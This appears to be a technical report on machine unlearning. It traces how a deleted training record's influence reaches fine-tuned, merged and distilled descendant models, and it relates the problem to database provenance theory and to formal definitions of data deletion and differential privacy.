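# Tracing and deleting a training example's influence across descendant models

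## How one training example reaches many models

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of training data from a trained model. Most research on it looks at a single model, but developers usually train a model further, average it with others, or use its output to train new ones. A record in the first model's training data can influence all of these later models. To delete the record properly, someone has to find them and work out how it affected each one.

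### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training usually begins with random weights. A program runs text through the model, compares the probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After billions or trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model and no longer needs the text.

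A given document's effect on a model's weights is hard to locate. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*: training draws documents in random batches, and each update starts from weights that all the earlier documents have already shaped. One document therefore affects every later update, and its effect can't be deleted cleanly the way a row can be deleted from a table.

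To fine-tune a model, a developer copies the base model's weights and continues training them on other data, such as medical questions. The new model therefore starts with whatever the base had learned. To save resources, the developer can instead freeze the existing weights and train an adapter, a small extra set of weights that works alongside them. The adapter file contains none of the base's weights, but training fitted the adapter to that particular base, and it does nothing useful without the base.

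### Merging

Model merging makes one model out of several by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The simplest recipe is an average. Suppose F and G are two fine-tunes of a base B. Write F's weights as B + f, where f is everything that fine-tuning changed, and G's as B + g. Their average is

B + (f + g)/2.

Averaging halves each parent's own changes but keeps everything the two parents share, including the base, at full strength. This doesn't determine how the merged model will behave, because fine-tuning may already have overwritten part of what B had learned.

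Merged models usually do have a common base, and for a good reason. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on the damage that averaging can do. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Under some smoothness assumptions, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of its parents by at most

(L/8) × ‖F − G‖²,

where L caps how sharply the loss can curve and ‖F − G‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Fine-tunes of one base lie close together, so the bound is small. Networks trained separately lie far apart and have their internal units in unrelated orders, and a plain average of them typically ruins both. The 392 merges of image models in *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) fit this picture: averaging did less harm where fine-tuning had moved the weights less.

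The common base's training data therefore reach the merged model by at least two routes, and sometimes by many more. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the Canadian company Cohere, describes how Cohere fine-tuned one model into six specialists (for code, mathematics, safety and so on) and merged them. It then trained six more specialists from the merged model by reinforcement learning and did a second merge. This gives 36 routes (6 × 6) through the specialists from the base model to the finished one.

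### Distillation and synthetic data

Unlike fine-tuning and merging, which reuse a model's weights, distillation uses its outputs. A developer trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. How much the student learns from the teacher depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer can access.

The fullest version uses the teacher's probabilities as labels. At each position in a text, the student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token,

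KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary, p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. It reaches zero only when the two agree on every token. If a text breaks off after "Yours ever," and the teacher gives 60% to one name and 5% to another, the student's training uses both figures, even if neither name occurs anywhere in the text. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes this as a richer signal than discrete outputs alone.

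*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports that many companies don't expose these probabilities to customers, which leaves the developer with only text. *SODA* (2026) describes plain fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote as the dominant method in that situation. Another method is on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng's *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as teacher guidance on text the student generated. A search of that training text would find no sentences by the teacher, because the teacher's influence is in the guidance.

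*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines synthetic data as text that a model generates and a developer uses to train that model or another one. There is no sharp line between this and distillation with text. People tend to call it distillation when they want to copy the teacher, and synthetic data when they want more or better training material.

Developers train on large quantities of synthetic text, much of it rewritten from web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that the makers of one dataset, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens. Such rephrasing aims to keep the information and improve the presentation. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models whose data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting selected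 web documents, for instance as questions and answers. The developers trained these models from random weights, so the models inherited no weights from earlier ones, but their training data included text that earlier models had generated.

Rewriting makes deletion harder, because a new version can keep a private fact while sharing no sentence with the original. An unusual record may well fade over successive generations, since text from models trained on model-written text drifts toward common patterns. But a tendency across a whole corpus is a poor predictor of what happens to one document, particularly one that the first model had memorized.

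### A letter and its descendants

In this example, a web crawler adds a private letter, d, to a corpus C. A company trains a base model B on C. It fine-tunes B separately on two different datasets to make F and G, then merges them into M. It also uses B to generate a synthetic dataset S, and trains a student model T on S, starting from random weights. An outside developer who has never seen C then builds an adapter A on T.

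A lineage graph records this history. Its nodes are artifacts, meaning anything that can carry learned information, such as a dataset, a model checkpoint (a saved set of weights), an adapter or a cache of model outputs. An arrow runs from one artifact to another when someone used the first to make the second. C points to B, which points to F, G and S. F and G both point to M, while S points to T and T points to A.

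| Arrow | What passes along it |
|---|---|
| C → B | Text, including d itself |
| B → F and B → G | A full copy of the weights |
| F → M and G → M | Weights, averaged |
| B → S | Text that B generated |
| S → T | That text, and no weights |
| T → A | No copied weights; training fits A to the frozen T |

An artifact's descendants are all the artifacts you can reach from it by following arrows. If we count d as a tiny dataset with an arrow to C, its descendants are C, B, F, G, M, S, T and A. The extra data that went into F and G also have arrows to those artifacts, but they don't descend from d.

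A descendant is a model that d could have affected, but not necessarily one that it did. If B would have written exactly the same S without the letter, there is nothing to remove from T and A, even though they are downstream of the letter. A lineage graph is much coarser than provenance polynomials, which are expressions that record exactly how source records combine into each output of an ordinary database query.

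### Unlearning and the retraining standard

Suppose the author of the letter asks for its removal. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, but how far that right applies to trained models is still disputed. Deleting d from C is easy but doesn't change B. Unlearning means changing B so that it behaves as if d had never been in C.

To say whether that has worked, one needs something to compare with, and the usual choice is a model that never had the data. The records up for deletion form the forget set, which here contains only d. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the batches, so the comparison has to be between probability distributions over possible models. In the definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out, adapted here to the letter, unlearning is exact when

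Unlearn(Train(C), {d}) has the same distribution as Train(C without d).

Looser versions of the retraining standard allow the two distributions to differ by a stated tolerance. Retraining from scratch meets the standard by construction, and researchers often call it the gold standard, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps that phrase in quotation marks. Retraining today's largest models often costs too much, which is why much of the field looks for shortcuts.

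The definition involves one training run, which is enough for B. But F, G, M, S, T and A each came from a further step, and correcting B changes none of them because they are separate files, some on other people's machines.

### Removing a datum and removing a behavior

"Unlearning" can mean removing everything a training record contributed to a model, or stopping something the model does, whatever its source. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of the second kind, a home robot that should drop its patient-care routine once the patient recovers. Whoever asks for this doesn't care which training records taught the routine. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for removing data, and they have a point, because either kind of removal can succeed while the other fails.

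Suppose the letter mentions an earthquake that a Wikipedia article in C also reports. A model retrained without the letter will still answer questions about the earthquake. This is the expected result, since the model would have learned the fact from the article anyway.

In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with profiles of invented professors. They built five documents in different styles, each containing the same 60 profiles plus 12 of its own, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all five. On a scale where 100 means complete overlap with the right answer, the model scored 83.8 on facts found only in the first document and 98.6 on the shared facts. When they trained the model again without the first document, its score on that document's unique facts fell to 5.2, while its score on the shared facts barely changed, at 98.3. None of the nine faster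 unlearning methods they tried came close to matching both scores. The method that best preserved the shared facts left the model scoring 74.0 on them and 55.1 on the facts it was meant to remove.

A model can generate a deleted detail even when no other document contains it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model that has learned from many other phone numbers may generate after every record containing it is deleted.

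Conversely, the behavior can stop while the datum's influence remains in the weights. The company could filter B's output to block anything from the letter, but this wouldn't change the weights, and whoever fine-tunes B copies them without the filter. Training B to refuse questions about the letter does change the weights, but perhaps not enough. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little more fine-tuning, or just storing the weights at lower precision, brought back supposedly forgotten material. Since F and G begin with more fine-tuning, a refusal in B is weak protection against what its descendants might reveal.

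Skills are harder still. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorized synthetic solutions to mathematics problems. When told to unlearn the solutions, its developer makes the model fail on those same problems, but the model may still solve other difficult problems because of what it learned from the solutions. Under the retraining standard, it may keep that ability only if a model trained without the solutions would also have had it, and this can't be determined by testing only the original problems.

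### Looking for traces

Membership inference is a common way to look for influence that remains after unlearning. Researchers guess from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data, often by checking whether the model assigns the record a higher probability than it assigns to comparable text it never trained on. Jeung and colleagues point out that even after ideal unlearning, a model may treat the forget set (the examples to be removed) differently from unseen text, because some of the content also occurs in the remaining data. They therefore compare each result with that of a model retrained without the forget set.

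The other tool is the canary, an invented record, such as a made-up name and number, that researchers plant in training data to measure its spread. Because nothing else in the data contains it, a clear trace in a later model almost certainly comes from the planted copy.

Before anyone can say that the letter is gone, they need evidence of which artifacts descend from d, how much of d each one still carries, and who can make or check a correction. The outside developer who made A may have no record that leads back past T. F started with all of B's weights and T with none, so there is no reason to expect them to carry the same amount of d. The company can retrain B and stop distributing T, but it can't change the copy of T on which the outside developer runs A, and the author of the letter can't inspect any of the weights.

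## What database theory proves about deleting a source record

Database researchers have worked for decades on a simpler version of this problem. They study which rows in a query's computed tables should disappear when someone deletes a row from a source table. This question has exact answers because a query consists of known operations on identifiable rows. The theory gives precise terms for how a deletion spreads to descendants, but its algorithms need a full list of the ways source records produce each output, and nobody has such a list for a trained model.

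### Views and provenance polynomials

A view is a table that a query computes from source tables. Most of the theory covers four operations and their combinations. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition. Projection keeps some of the columns and merges any rows that become identical. A join combines rows that have the same value in a shared column, and a union pools the rows of two tables.

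*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example with three source rows, labelled p, r and s. The entries a to g are arbitrary values, so the d in this table is unrelated to any d elsewhere in this report.

| Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

Their query pairs rows that agree in column B or column C, and a row may pair with itself. For each pair, it outputs the first row's A and the second row's C. Two of the five output rows are (d, e) and (f, e).

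The simplest record of an output's origin is the set of source rows that contributed to it, which Green and colleagues call its why-provenance. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, calls this set "which" and uses "why" for a more detailed record. The outputs (d, e) and (f, e) both have the why-provenance {r, s}. Yet deleting r removes only (d, e), and the set {r, s} does not explain the difference.

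Green and colleagues therefore give each source row its own variable and do arithmetic with the variables. When the query uses rows jointly, as in a join, the variables multiply. When it reaches the same output in alternative ways, as in a union or a projection, the results add. Row r pairs with itself through column B, with itself again through column C, and with s through column C, so the provenance polynomial of (d, e) is

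r·r + r·r + r·s = 2r² + rs.

The same steps with s in place of r give 2s² + rs for (f, e). Each term describes a way of deriving the output, and its coefficient is the number of derivations of that form.

Deleting r means setting it to 0. The polynomial of (d, e) becomes 0, so that row leaves the view. The polynomial of (f, e) becomes 2s², so that row stays, with two of its three derivations intact. The deletion also removes (a, e) and (d, c), which both have the polynomial pr, but doesn't change (a, c), which has 2p².

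A witness is a minimal set of source rows that is enough to produce an output. The only witness of (d, e) is {r}. The term rs does not add another, because r is enough without s. The only witness of (f, e) is {s}. An output disappears exactly when a deletion removes at least one row from each of its witnesses.

The arithmetic works because the labels form a commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the familiar laws (order doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, anything times 0 is 0) but need not allow subtraction. Green and colleagues prove that the usual rules for rewriting a query hold for labeled rows exactly when the labels form such a semiring. Polynomials are the most general labels of this kind, so a system can compute them once and substitute other values later. Substituting "true" and "false" shows which outputs survive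 a deletion. Substituting whole numbers gives the number of copies of each output. If the source table holds 5 copies of r and 1 of s, the row (d, e) appears 2·5² + 5·1 = 55 times.

The most useful guarantee for deletion, which *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) calls the Deletion Property, is that setting the deleted rows to 0 gives the same polynomial as rerunning the query on the smaller database. This holds because a polynomial is a sum over derivations, and the substitution removes only the derivations that use a deleted row, leaving the sum that the smaller database would have produced.

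This is the database counterpart of the retraining standard, and a database can meet it without rerunning anything. *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries* (2020) describes the substitution as much more efficient than deleting the row and starting over. However, the system has to keep the provenance, which added about 30% overhead in a system called Orchestra, according to Tannen.

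### From an unwanted output back to its sources

So far, the task has been to find what depends on a given source row. The opposite task is to choose which source rows to delete so that an unwanted row disappears from a view. In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) call the first task trivial and the second "far less trivial".

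In 2002 Buneman, Khanna and Tan, in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, studied how hard that choice is. They use an example with two source tables, one listing which users belong to which groups and the other listing which groups share which files. The view lists every user together with every file that the user can reach. Suppose Ana can open a payroll file through two groups, Finance and Managers. Her row in the view has the polynomial

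u₁g₁ + u₂g₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are her memberships and g₁ and g₂ are the groups' rights to the file. To cut her off, an administrator must break both products. For each group, that means taking Ana out of the group or taking the file out of it, so there are four ways to do it, and 2ⁿ ways if Ana and the file share n groups. Taking Ana out of Finance may cost her other Finance files. Taking the file out of Finance may cut off Ana's colleagues.

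Two numbers measure the damage. The source side effect is the number of source rows deleted, and the view side effect is the number of other rows the view loses. Minimizing one does not always minimize the other. Freire and colleagues give a query where deleting one source row removes the unwanted output and another output, while deleting two different rows removes only the unwanted output.

Buneman and colleagues grouped queries by the operations they use. Below, "polynomial" means that some algorithm always finishes in time that grows polynomially with the size of the database. Nobody knows such an algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

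| Operations in the query | Deciding whether a deletion with no view side effect exists | Finding the fewest source deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, projection, union | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Selection, join | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Includes projection and join | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Includes join and union | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Without joins, each source row produces outputs on its own. An unwanted output then has a polynomial like r + s, and removing it requires deleting all of those rows. With joins but no projection or union, every output has a single witness. Deleting any member of the witness removes the output, so an algorithm can try each member and choose the best deletion. Projection and join together give an output many witnesses, with many ways to break each one. Choosing among them is difficult because every choice also affects other outputs.

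Buneman and colleagues prove that the choice is hard by encoding a logic problem in tables like Ana's. For each group that Ana and the file share, the administrator decides whether to remove Ana or the file. Another user who reaches the file through three of those groups keeps access only if the file stays in at least one of them. Similarly, if Ana reaches another file through three of the groups, she keeps access to it only if she stays in at least one. Each of these permissions therefore puts a condition on three of the decisions. Deciding whether all the conditions can hold at once is a version of satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem.

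The smallest set of source deletions is easy to find in Ana's case. Her routes to the file have no rows in common, so the administrator needs exactly one deletion per shared group. An NP-hard entry in the table means only that the class contains some hard queries, and later researchers have tried to identify them. Freire and colleagues showed that, among queries that use each table only once, the ones for which finding the fewest source deletions is hard are exactly those that contain a structure they call a triad. Panigrahi, Patwa and Roy (2019), in *Generalized Deletion Propagation on Counting Conjunctive Query Answers*, studied removing any k or more outputs instead of a chosen one, and found this NP-hard even for a simple query where removing a chosen output is easy.

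Bodirsky and Semanišinová (2026), in *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries*, consider the problem of removing at most u arrows from a directed graph so that none of a given list of patterns occurs in it. They prove that for every such list, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. The same is conjectured for all queries of this type, but the conjecture is still open.

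Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, take a more practical approach and cover all these variants with one integer program. The program has a variable X for each source row, each witness and each view row, which is 1 if the item goes and 0 if it stays. For Ana's file, with witnesses w₁ and w₂ and the unwanted view row v, the main constraints are

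X(u₁) + X(g₁) ≥ X(w₁)
X(u₂) + X(g₂) ≥ X(w₂)
X(w₁) ≥ X(v)
X(w₂) ≥ X(v)
X(v) = 1.

The last line requires the row to be removed. The two lines before it then require both witnesses to be removed, and the first two lines allow a witness to be removed only if one of its source rows is. A user can also specify views that must keep a certain number of rows, and views that should lose as few or as many rows as possible.

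Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but that describes the worst case, which a good solver may rarely encounter. Solvers start by letting the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. If the fractional version has the same optimum as the original, they can finish quickly. Makhija and Gatterbauer prove that their formulation has this property in all the cases already known to be polynomial, and they conjecture that it holds in every polynomial case. They also tested it on more than 500,000 US flights by 17 airlines, with made-up costs. The task was to cut an airline's costs by 2% while keeping its popular connections and losing as few others as possible, and most instances took well under a minute to solve.

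### Model lineages in the same notation

Deleting a training record from a model corresponds to the forward problem, in which someone names the record d and asks what should change downstream. Removing a behavior corresponds to the reverse problem, in which someone points to an output, such as instructions for making a weapon, and asks which training records to remove so that the model stops producing it. In the reverse problem, the source side effect is the amount of training data lost, and the view side effect is whatever else the model can no longer do.

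The running example can also be given provenance labels. Let c stand for the rest of the corpus, x and y for the datasets used to fine-tune F and G, and z for the outside developer's data. At the level of whole artifacts, every arrow in the lineage graph represents joint use, because the company needed all of B and all of x to make F exactly as it did.

| Artifact | Provenance |
|---|---|
| Corpus C, base B, synthetic data S, student T | dc |
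| Fine-tune F | dcx |
| Fine-tune G | dcy |
| Merged model M | d²c²xy |
| Adapter A | dcz |

Setting d to 0 turns every entry into 0, which flags all of the letter's descendants but gives no reason to look at one before another. M has d² because the letter reaches it by two routes, but the exponent only counts routes and doesn't measure influence. Cohere's *Command A* has 36 routes from the base model, so it would have d³⁶, although averaging the specialists didn't make anything the base had learned 36 times stronger.

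Tannen says that tracking joint use alone is "basically like keeping a log". The polynomials for (d, e) and (f, e) were informative because they also had plus signs, which record alternatives. Without alternatives, provenance reduces to what *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) calls the lineage semiring, which on a graph gives only the set of reachable labels, and the lineage graph already contained that information.

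A value of 0 also overstates what deletion would change. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) applies the same rule to records of data workflows. A step that uses its inputs jointly disappears when any input does, and other steps disappear only when all their inputs do. In one example, deleting a single user request removes nearly the whole graph. The paper notes that what remains may not match any run that could really have happened. Likewise, a zero for B means only that the company couldn't have made this exact file in the same way without the letter. It could still have trained a base model without the letter, and that model would probably have been very similar to B.

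Labels on facts are more useful than labels on files. The letter d and a Wikipedia article e both report the earthquake, so that fact has provenance d + e. Deleting the letter sets d to 0 and leaves e, so the fact survives, as the shared facts did in Jeung and colleagues' retrained model. Suppose the letter also places its author in a certain town the week of the earthquake, and only the article says the earthquake struck there. The conclusion that the author lived through the earthquake depends on both documents, so it has provenance de, and deleting either document removes it.

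The same polynomials show how the two kinds of request differ. A request to delete the letter requires only d = 0. To stop the model from describing the earthquake, e must be 0 as well, which also removes anything else the model learned only from the article.

Exact provenance is practical for training data until training begins, since cleaning and filtering a corpus are ordinary data operations. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that carries each author's identity through these steps, so that a removal request leads to particular records. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, tracking records instead of whole datasets cut over-deletion from 101 times to 1.3 times. It slowed processing by 1.3 to 4.0% with one common data library and by 2.1 to 19.0% with another. When Xue used the results as forget sets for unlearning on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they did less damage to the rest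 of what the model had learned than random forget sets of the same size. The tool can find the letter's copies in C, but it does not measure how much of the letter is in B.

### Where training departs from a query

The complexity results above are for monotone queries, where adding a source row never removes an output, so a deletion can only remove outputs. Training isn't monotone. A document that corrects a popular error makes a model less likely to repeat it, and examples of refusals stop the model from answering some questions, so deleting such records can bring outputs back. Deleting a record can also bring back other records during data curation, before training. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (2026) deals with curation in which one record suppresses another. If a filter for near-duplicates kept the letter and dropped a second copy, rerunning the filter without the letter would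 let the second copy in.

Once outputs can depend on something being absent, setting labels to 0 can give wrong answers. Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, show this with a graph that has three points a, b and c and the arrows a → b, b → a and b → c. They call a point dominant if it has an arrow to every other point and none of those points has an arrow back. No point in this graph is dominant, and the provenance of that statement is

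(r̄ + t)·p·(1 + q + s̄).

Here p, q and t label the arrows a → b, b → c and b → a, while r̄ and s̄ label two absent arrows, a → c and c → b. The factor p is included because b would be dominant if the arrow a → b were absent.

If we now delete a → b and b → c, setting p and q to 0 gives 0, which would mean that some point has become dominant. But b still isn't dominant, because it has lost its arrow to c, so the statement remains true. The polynomial has no term for the absence of b → c, because that arrow existed when the polynomial was computed.

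Grädel and Tannen fix this by giving each arrow that might change two labels, one for its presence and one for its absence. They compute the provenance with both labels in place, and only then set to 0 whichever label is false in the new graph. The result is

(p̄ + r̄ + t)·q̄·(1 + s̄),

which isn't 0, as it should be. The fix depends on having a logical formula that can be evaluated before anyone decides which arrows exist. For a model, the equivalent would be an expression for what training produces with and without each document. Anyone who had that could read off the retrained model directly and would have no need for unlearning.

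Influence also comes in degrees. Deleting the letter might lower the probability that B names its author from 4% to 3% without adding or removing any possible output. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) frames the problem as predicting how likely a model would have been to produce something if its training data had left out an artist's work. It reports that predictions from existing methods often correlate only weakly with the true answer.

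Database theory does have a measure of how much an output depends on a record, which Freire and colleagues call causal responsibility. It is based on how many other records would have to be deleted before deleting this one would remove the output. The earthquake has provenance d + e, so the letter becomes decisive after one deletion, the article's. If a thousand articles reported the earthquake, it would take a thousand deletions, and the letter's responsibility would be tiny. The measure ranks records by how replaceable they are, but it still assumes that each output is either present or absent.

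For numerical outputs, *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) attaches provenance to the values inside a calculation as well as to the rows. A sum of 10 from row r and 20 from row s keeps the two amounts separate, so setting r to 0 leaves 20. If training added a fixed amount to the weights for each document, one could delete the letter from B in the same way. But removing the letter also changes what every later document adds. Deletion is more manageable in simpler models such as regression, for which *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* cites provenance-based updates.

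Removing a behavior by finding its sources is harder still. Makhija and Gatterbauer's program takes as input the witnesses of every output, which a database can list for a query. For a language model, the direct way to check whether a set of documents is responsible for a behavior is to retrain without them, and a corpus of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets. A developer can narrow the search with influence estimates, but these don't guarantee that the chosen deletions will work or that a smaller set wouldn't have worked too.

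When a query isn't monotone, adding records can also remove an output. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) describes work by Comer and Tannen on repairing a query's answer with the fewest insertions and deletions combined. The counterpart for a model is further training on refusals, which removes no training record but takes far less effort than searching the corpus for the sources of a behavior.

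## Definitions of deletion that cover derived data

The retraining standard compares one model with another. But an organization that receives a deletion request often holds many other things it made from the record, such as summaries, statistics, cached outputs and further models, and it may have given some of them to others.

AI agents that keep notes between conversations have this problem on a small scale. They store a user's messages and the summaries a model wrote from them. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports an experiment with 35 planted secrets. Encryption-based deletion made the original messages unreadable, but the model's summaries and notes still contained the exact secret in 14 cases. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original message removed no more from the summaries than deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned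 input, deleting it, and replacing it with a redaction marker all worked. These repairs are easy when someone knows which summary came from which message.

### As if the record had never arrived

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define deletion by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a user gives data to a collector and later asks the collector to delete all of it. In the ideal world, the same user stays silent. Everyone else, including possible attackers, follows the same rules in both. The collector is deletion-compliant if no yes-or-no test can tell the worlds apart by examining the collector's memory and everything that other people saw:

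|Pr[test(real) = yes] − Pr[test(ideal) = yes]| ≤ η(λ),

where η(λ) becomes negligible as the security parameter λ (roughly, the length of the secret keys) grows.

The test covers the collector's whole memory, so the collector must also remove the data's influence from anything it derived from the data. For the company that trained B on the letter d, that memory includes B, F, G, M, S and T. Garg and colleagues point out that the test goes further than European law, which they read as requiring deletion of the data but not of the results of processing it.

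Users can create connections that no collector could know about. Suppose a collector gives each user a pseudonym by scrambling the real name in a secret, reversible way. A user registers, receives her pseudonym, and opens a second account with that pseudonym as her name. She then asks the collector to delete the first account. After deleting it, the collector could still recover her real name by unscrambling the name on the second account. Garg and colleagues don't hold the collector responsible for this. Their guarantee covers only users who ask for the deletion of everything they sent and who pass nothing on to other people. Similarly, the company can't be expected to find a paraphrase of the letter that its author once posted under another name.

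The company can be expected to keep records. The definition doesn't explicitly require this, but Garg and colleagues argue that a collector must track how it uses each person's data, because otherwise it won't know what to delete. They call such a collector diligent, and they also assume that it is honest. In general, no collector can prove to a user that it has deleted something, since it could have kept a secret copy.

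The definition also covers what other people saw, so a compliant collector can never show one user's data to anyone else. Garg and colleagues therefore offer a conditional version for collectors that share data with recipients who also delete on request. They give the example of a small company that rents storage from a larger one and forwards each deletion request to it. If the company that holds T shared it on these terms, the outside developer would have to be able to correct the adapter A.

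### Control without secrecy

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that Garg and colleagues' definition, which they call deletion-as-confidentiality, rules out ordinary services. Once people have read Alice's post on a public bulletin board, what they have seen can't match a world in which she never posted. The paper proposes deletion-as-control instead, which lets the holder use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards, the holder's memory may depend on her data only insofar as the data had already affected what other people did.

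To check this, one records every message that other people sent to the holder, and replays those messages to a fresh copy of the holder's system with Alice absent. The system uses random numbers. There must be a way to choose them for the replay so that it ends with the same memory as the real run (except with probability δ), and the chosen numbers must look almost like ordinary random ones. "Almost" means that for every event E, the two distributions P and Q satisfy

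P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ.

If Bob copied Alice's post onto the board, the replay includes Bob's copy, so the copy may stay when Alice's own post goes.

Under this definition the company must still correct the models it holds, but it isn't responsible for the outside developer's copy of T. The definition also leaves a loophole for text that the outside developer generates with T and publishes. If the company's crawler collects that text for the next corpus, the company may keep it, even if it repeats the letter, because it counts as someone else's message.

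Deletion-as-confidentiality is stronger in spirit because it restricts what anyone ever learns, but it covers fewer situations. Cohen and colleagues prove that it implies deletion-as-control only for users who send nothing to other people and who delete only when the outside world prompts them to. One of their counterexamples is a system that gives each user a secret channel number and ignores a user's deletion request if anyone else has sent in that number. This system satisfies deletion-as-confidentiality, which covers only users who keep their numbers to themselves, but fails deletion-as-control, which also protects a user who told a friend her number.

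### Rolling back what can be inferred

A database can reveal a deleted value through the values that remain. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called Pre-insertion Post-Erasure Equivalence, or P2E2. After a value is deleted, no one should be able to infer more about it from the database's dependencies than they could when it was inserted.

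In the paper's example, everyone in the city of Irvine has area code 714 or 949. Someone enters Alice's area code, 949, and later her city, Irvine. If Alice then deletes the area code, the city still narrows it down to two possibilities. That inference wasn't possible when the area code was entered, so the city must be deleted too. If the city had been entered first, it could stay. Two databases with identical contents can therefore need different deletions, depending on the order in which the data was entered.

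P2E2 can require deleting more than the retraining standard does. Suppose a news article that reveals the letter's contents entered the corpus after the letter. Retraining without the letter would leave the article in the corpus, but P2E2, applied literally, would remove it. The method also needs a list of the dependencies, which nobody has for a language model.

*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra et al., 2026) extends the problem of deletion to derived artifacts, including views, caches and learned models. It distinguishes logical deletion, after which queries no longer return the value, from physical deletion, which removes the bytes, and semantic deletion, which limits what people can still infer. For example, if a company completely erases an employee's pay band but keeps the pay band of a colleague with the same team, title and level,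 someone could still infer the erased value.

A deletion can also reveal information about the deleted data. Suppose team and job title predict pay only for bands B3 and above. If the system deletes an employee's team and title to block that inference, an observer learns that the hidden band is probably B3 or higher. None of the database systems that Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues classify controls this leak. Similarly, if a company responded to a deletion request by retraining only its medical model, that would suggest the record was medical. A successful deletion also may not last, because an artifact built later can make the value inferable again.

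### Causal and distributional exactness

S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, distinguish two properties that people often call "exact" deletion. A model has causal exactness if no step of the computation that produced it used the deleted data or anything derived from them. It has distributional exactness if it meets the retraining standard with no tolerance.

A running total can have distributional exactness without causal exactness. Suppose three people contribute 4, 7 and 10, for a total of 21. The third person asks for deletion, and the holder subtracts 10. The result is 11, the same as if the holder had added only 4 and 7, but the holder used the 10 to compute it.

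The reverse happens if the company discards B and trains a replacement on C without the letter, but for half as long. The replacement has causal exactness because no step used the letter, but it differs from the model that the original procedure would have produced without the letter. S K and colleagues' own method, which retrains part of a system with guidance from models that never saw the deleted data, produces a result that differs in the same way.

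Someone with complete records can check causal exactness by looking for a path from d in the lineage graph, but the result depends on what counts as derived. S K and colleagues count the deleted samples and any numbers computed from affected weights. But their method divides the training data using a model trained on all of it, and keeps that division after a deletion. On a strict reading, the deleted records still influence which data each part of the system trains on.

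When a descendant uses several artifacts, it isn't enough for each one separately to have the same distribution as if the deleted example had never been used. Cohen and colleagues describe a system that starts from a random string of bits and flips some of them according to each message it receives. Its final state has the same distribution whether or not a particular user sent a message. But anyone who kept the starting string can compare it with the final one and recover the combined effect of all the messages.

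### Differential privacy

The definitions so far mostly concern repair after a request. Differential privacy limits a record's influence in advance. A randomized training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets C and C′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible results,

Pr[Train(C) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(C′) ∈ E] + δ.

The two datasets can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions.

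Anything computed from the trained model inherits the bound, a fact called post-processing. Let g be any later procedure that uses the model and some random numbers r, but has no other access to the record. For a fixed r, let E_r be the set of models that g turns into a result in E. Then

Pr[g(Train(C), r) ∈ E]
= Pr[Train(C) ∈ E_r]
≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(C′) ∈ E_r] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[g(Train(C′), r) ∈ E] + δ.

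Averaging over r preserves the inequality, which completes the proof. Here g could be fine-tuning, merging, generating synthetic text, or all of these in a row, and the company doesn't need to know which.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the letter can't change the probability of any downstream event by more than a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. If T would output the name of the letter's author 4% of the time without the letter, it would do so between 2.4% and 6.6% of the time with it.

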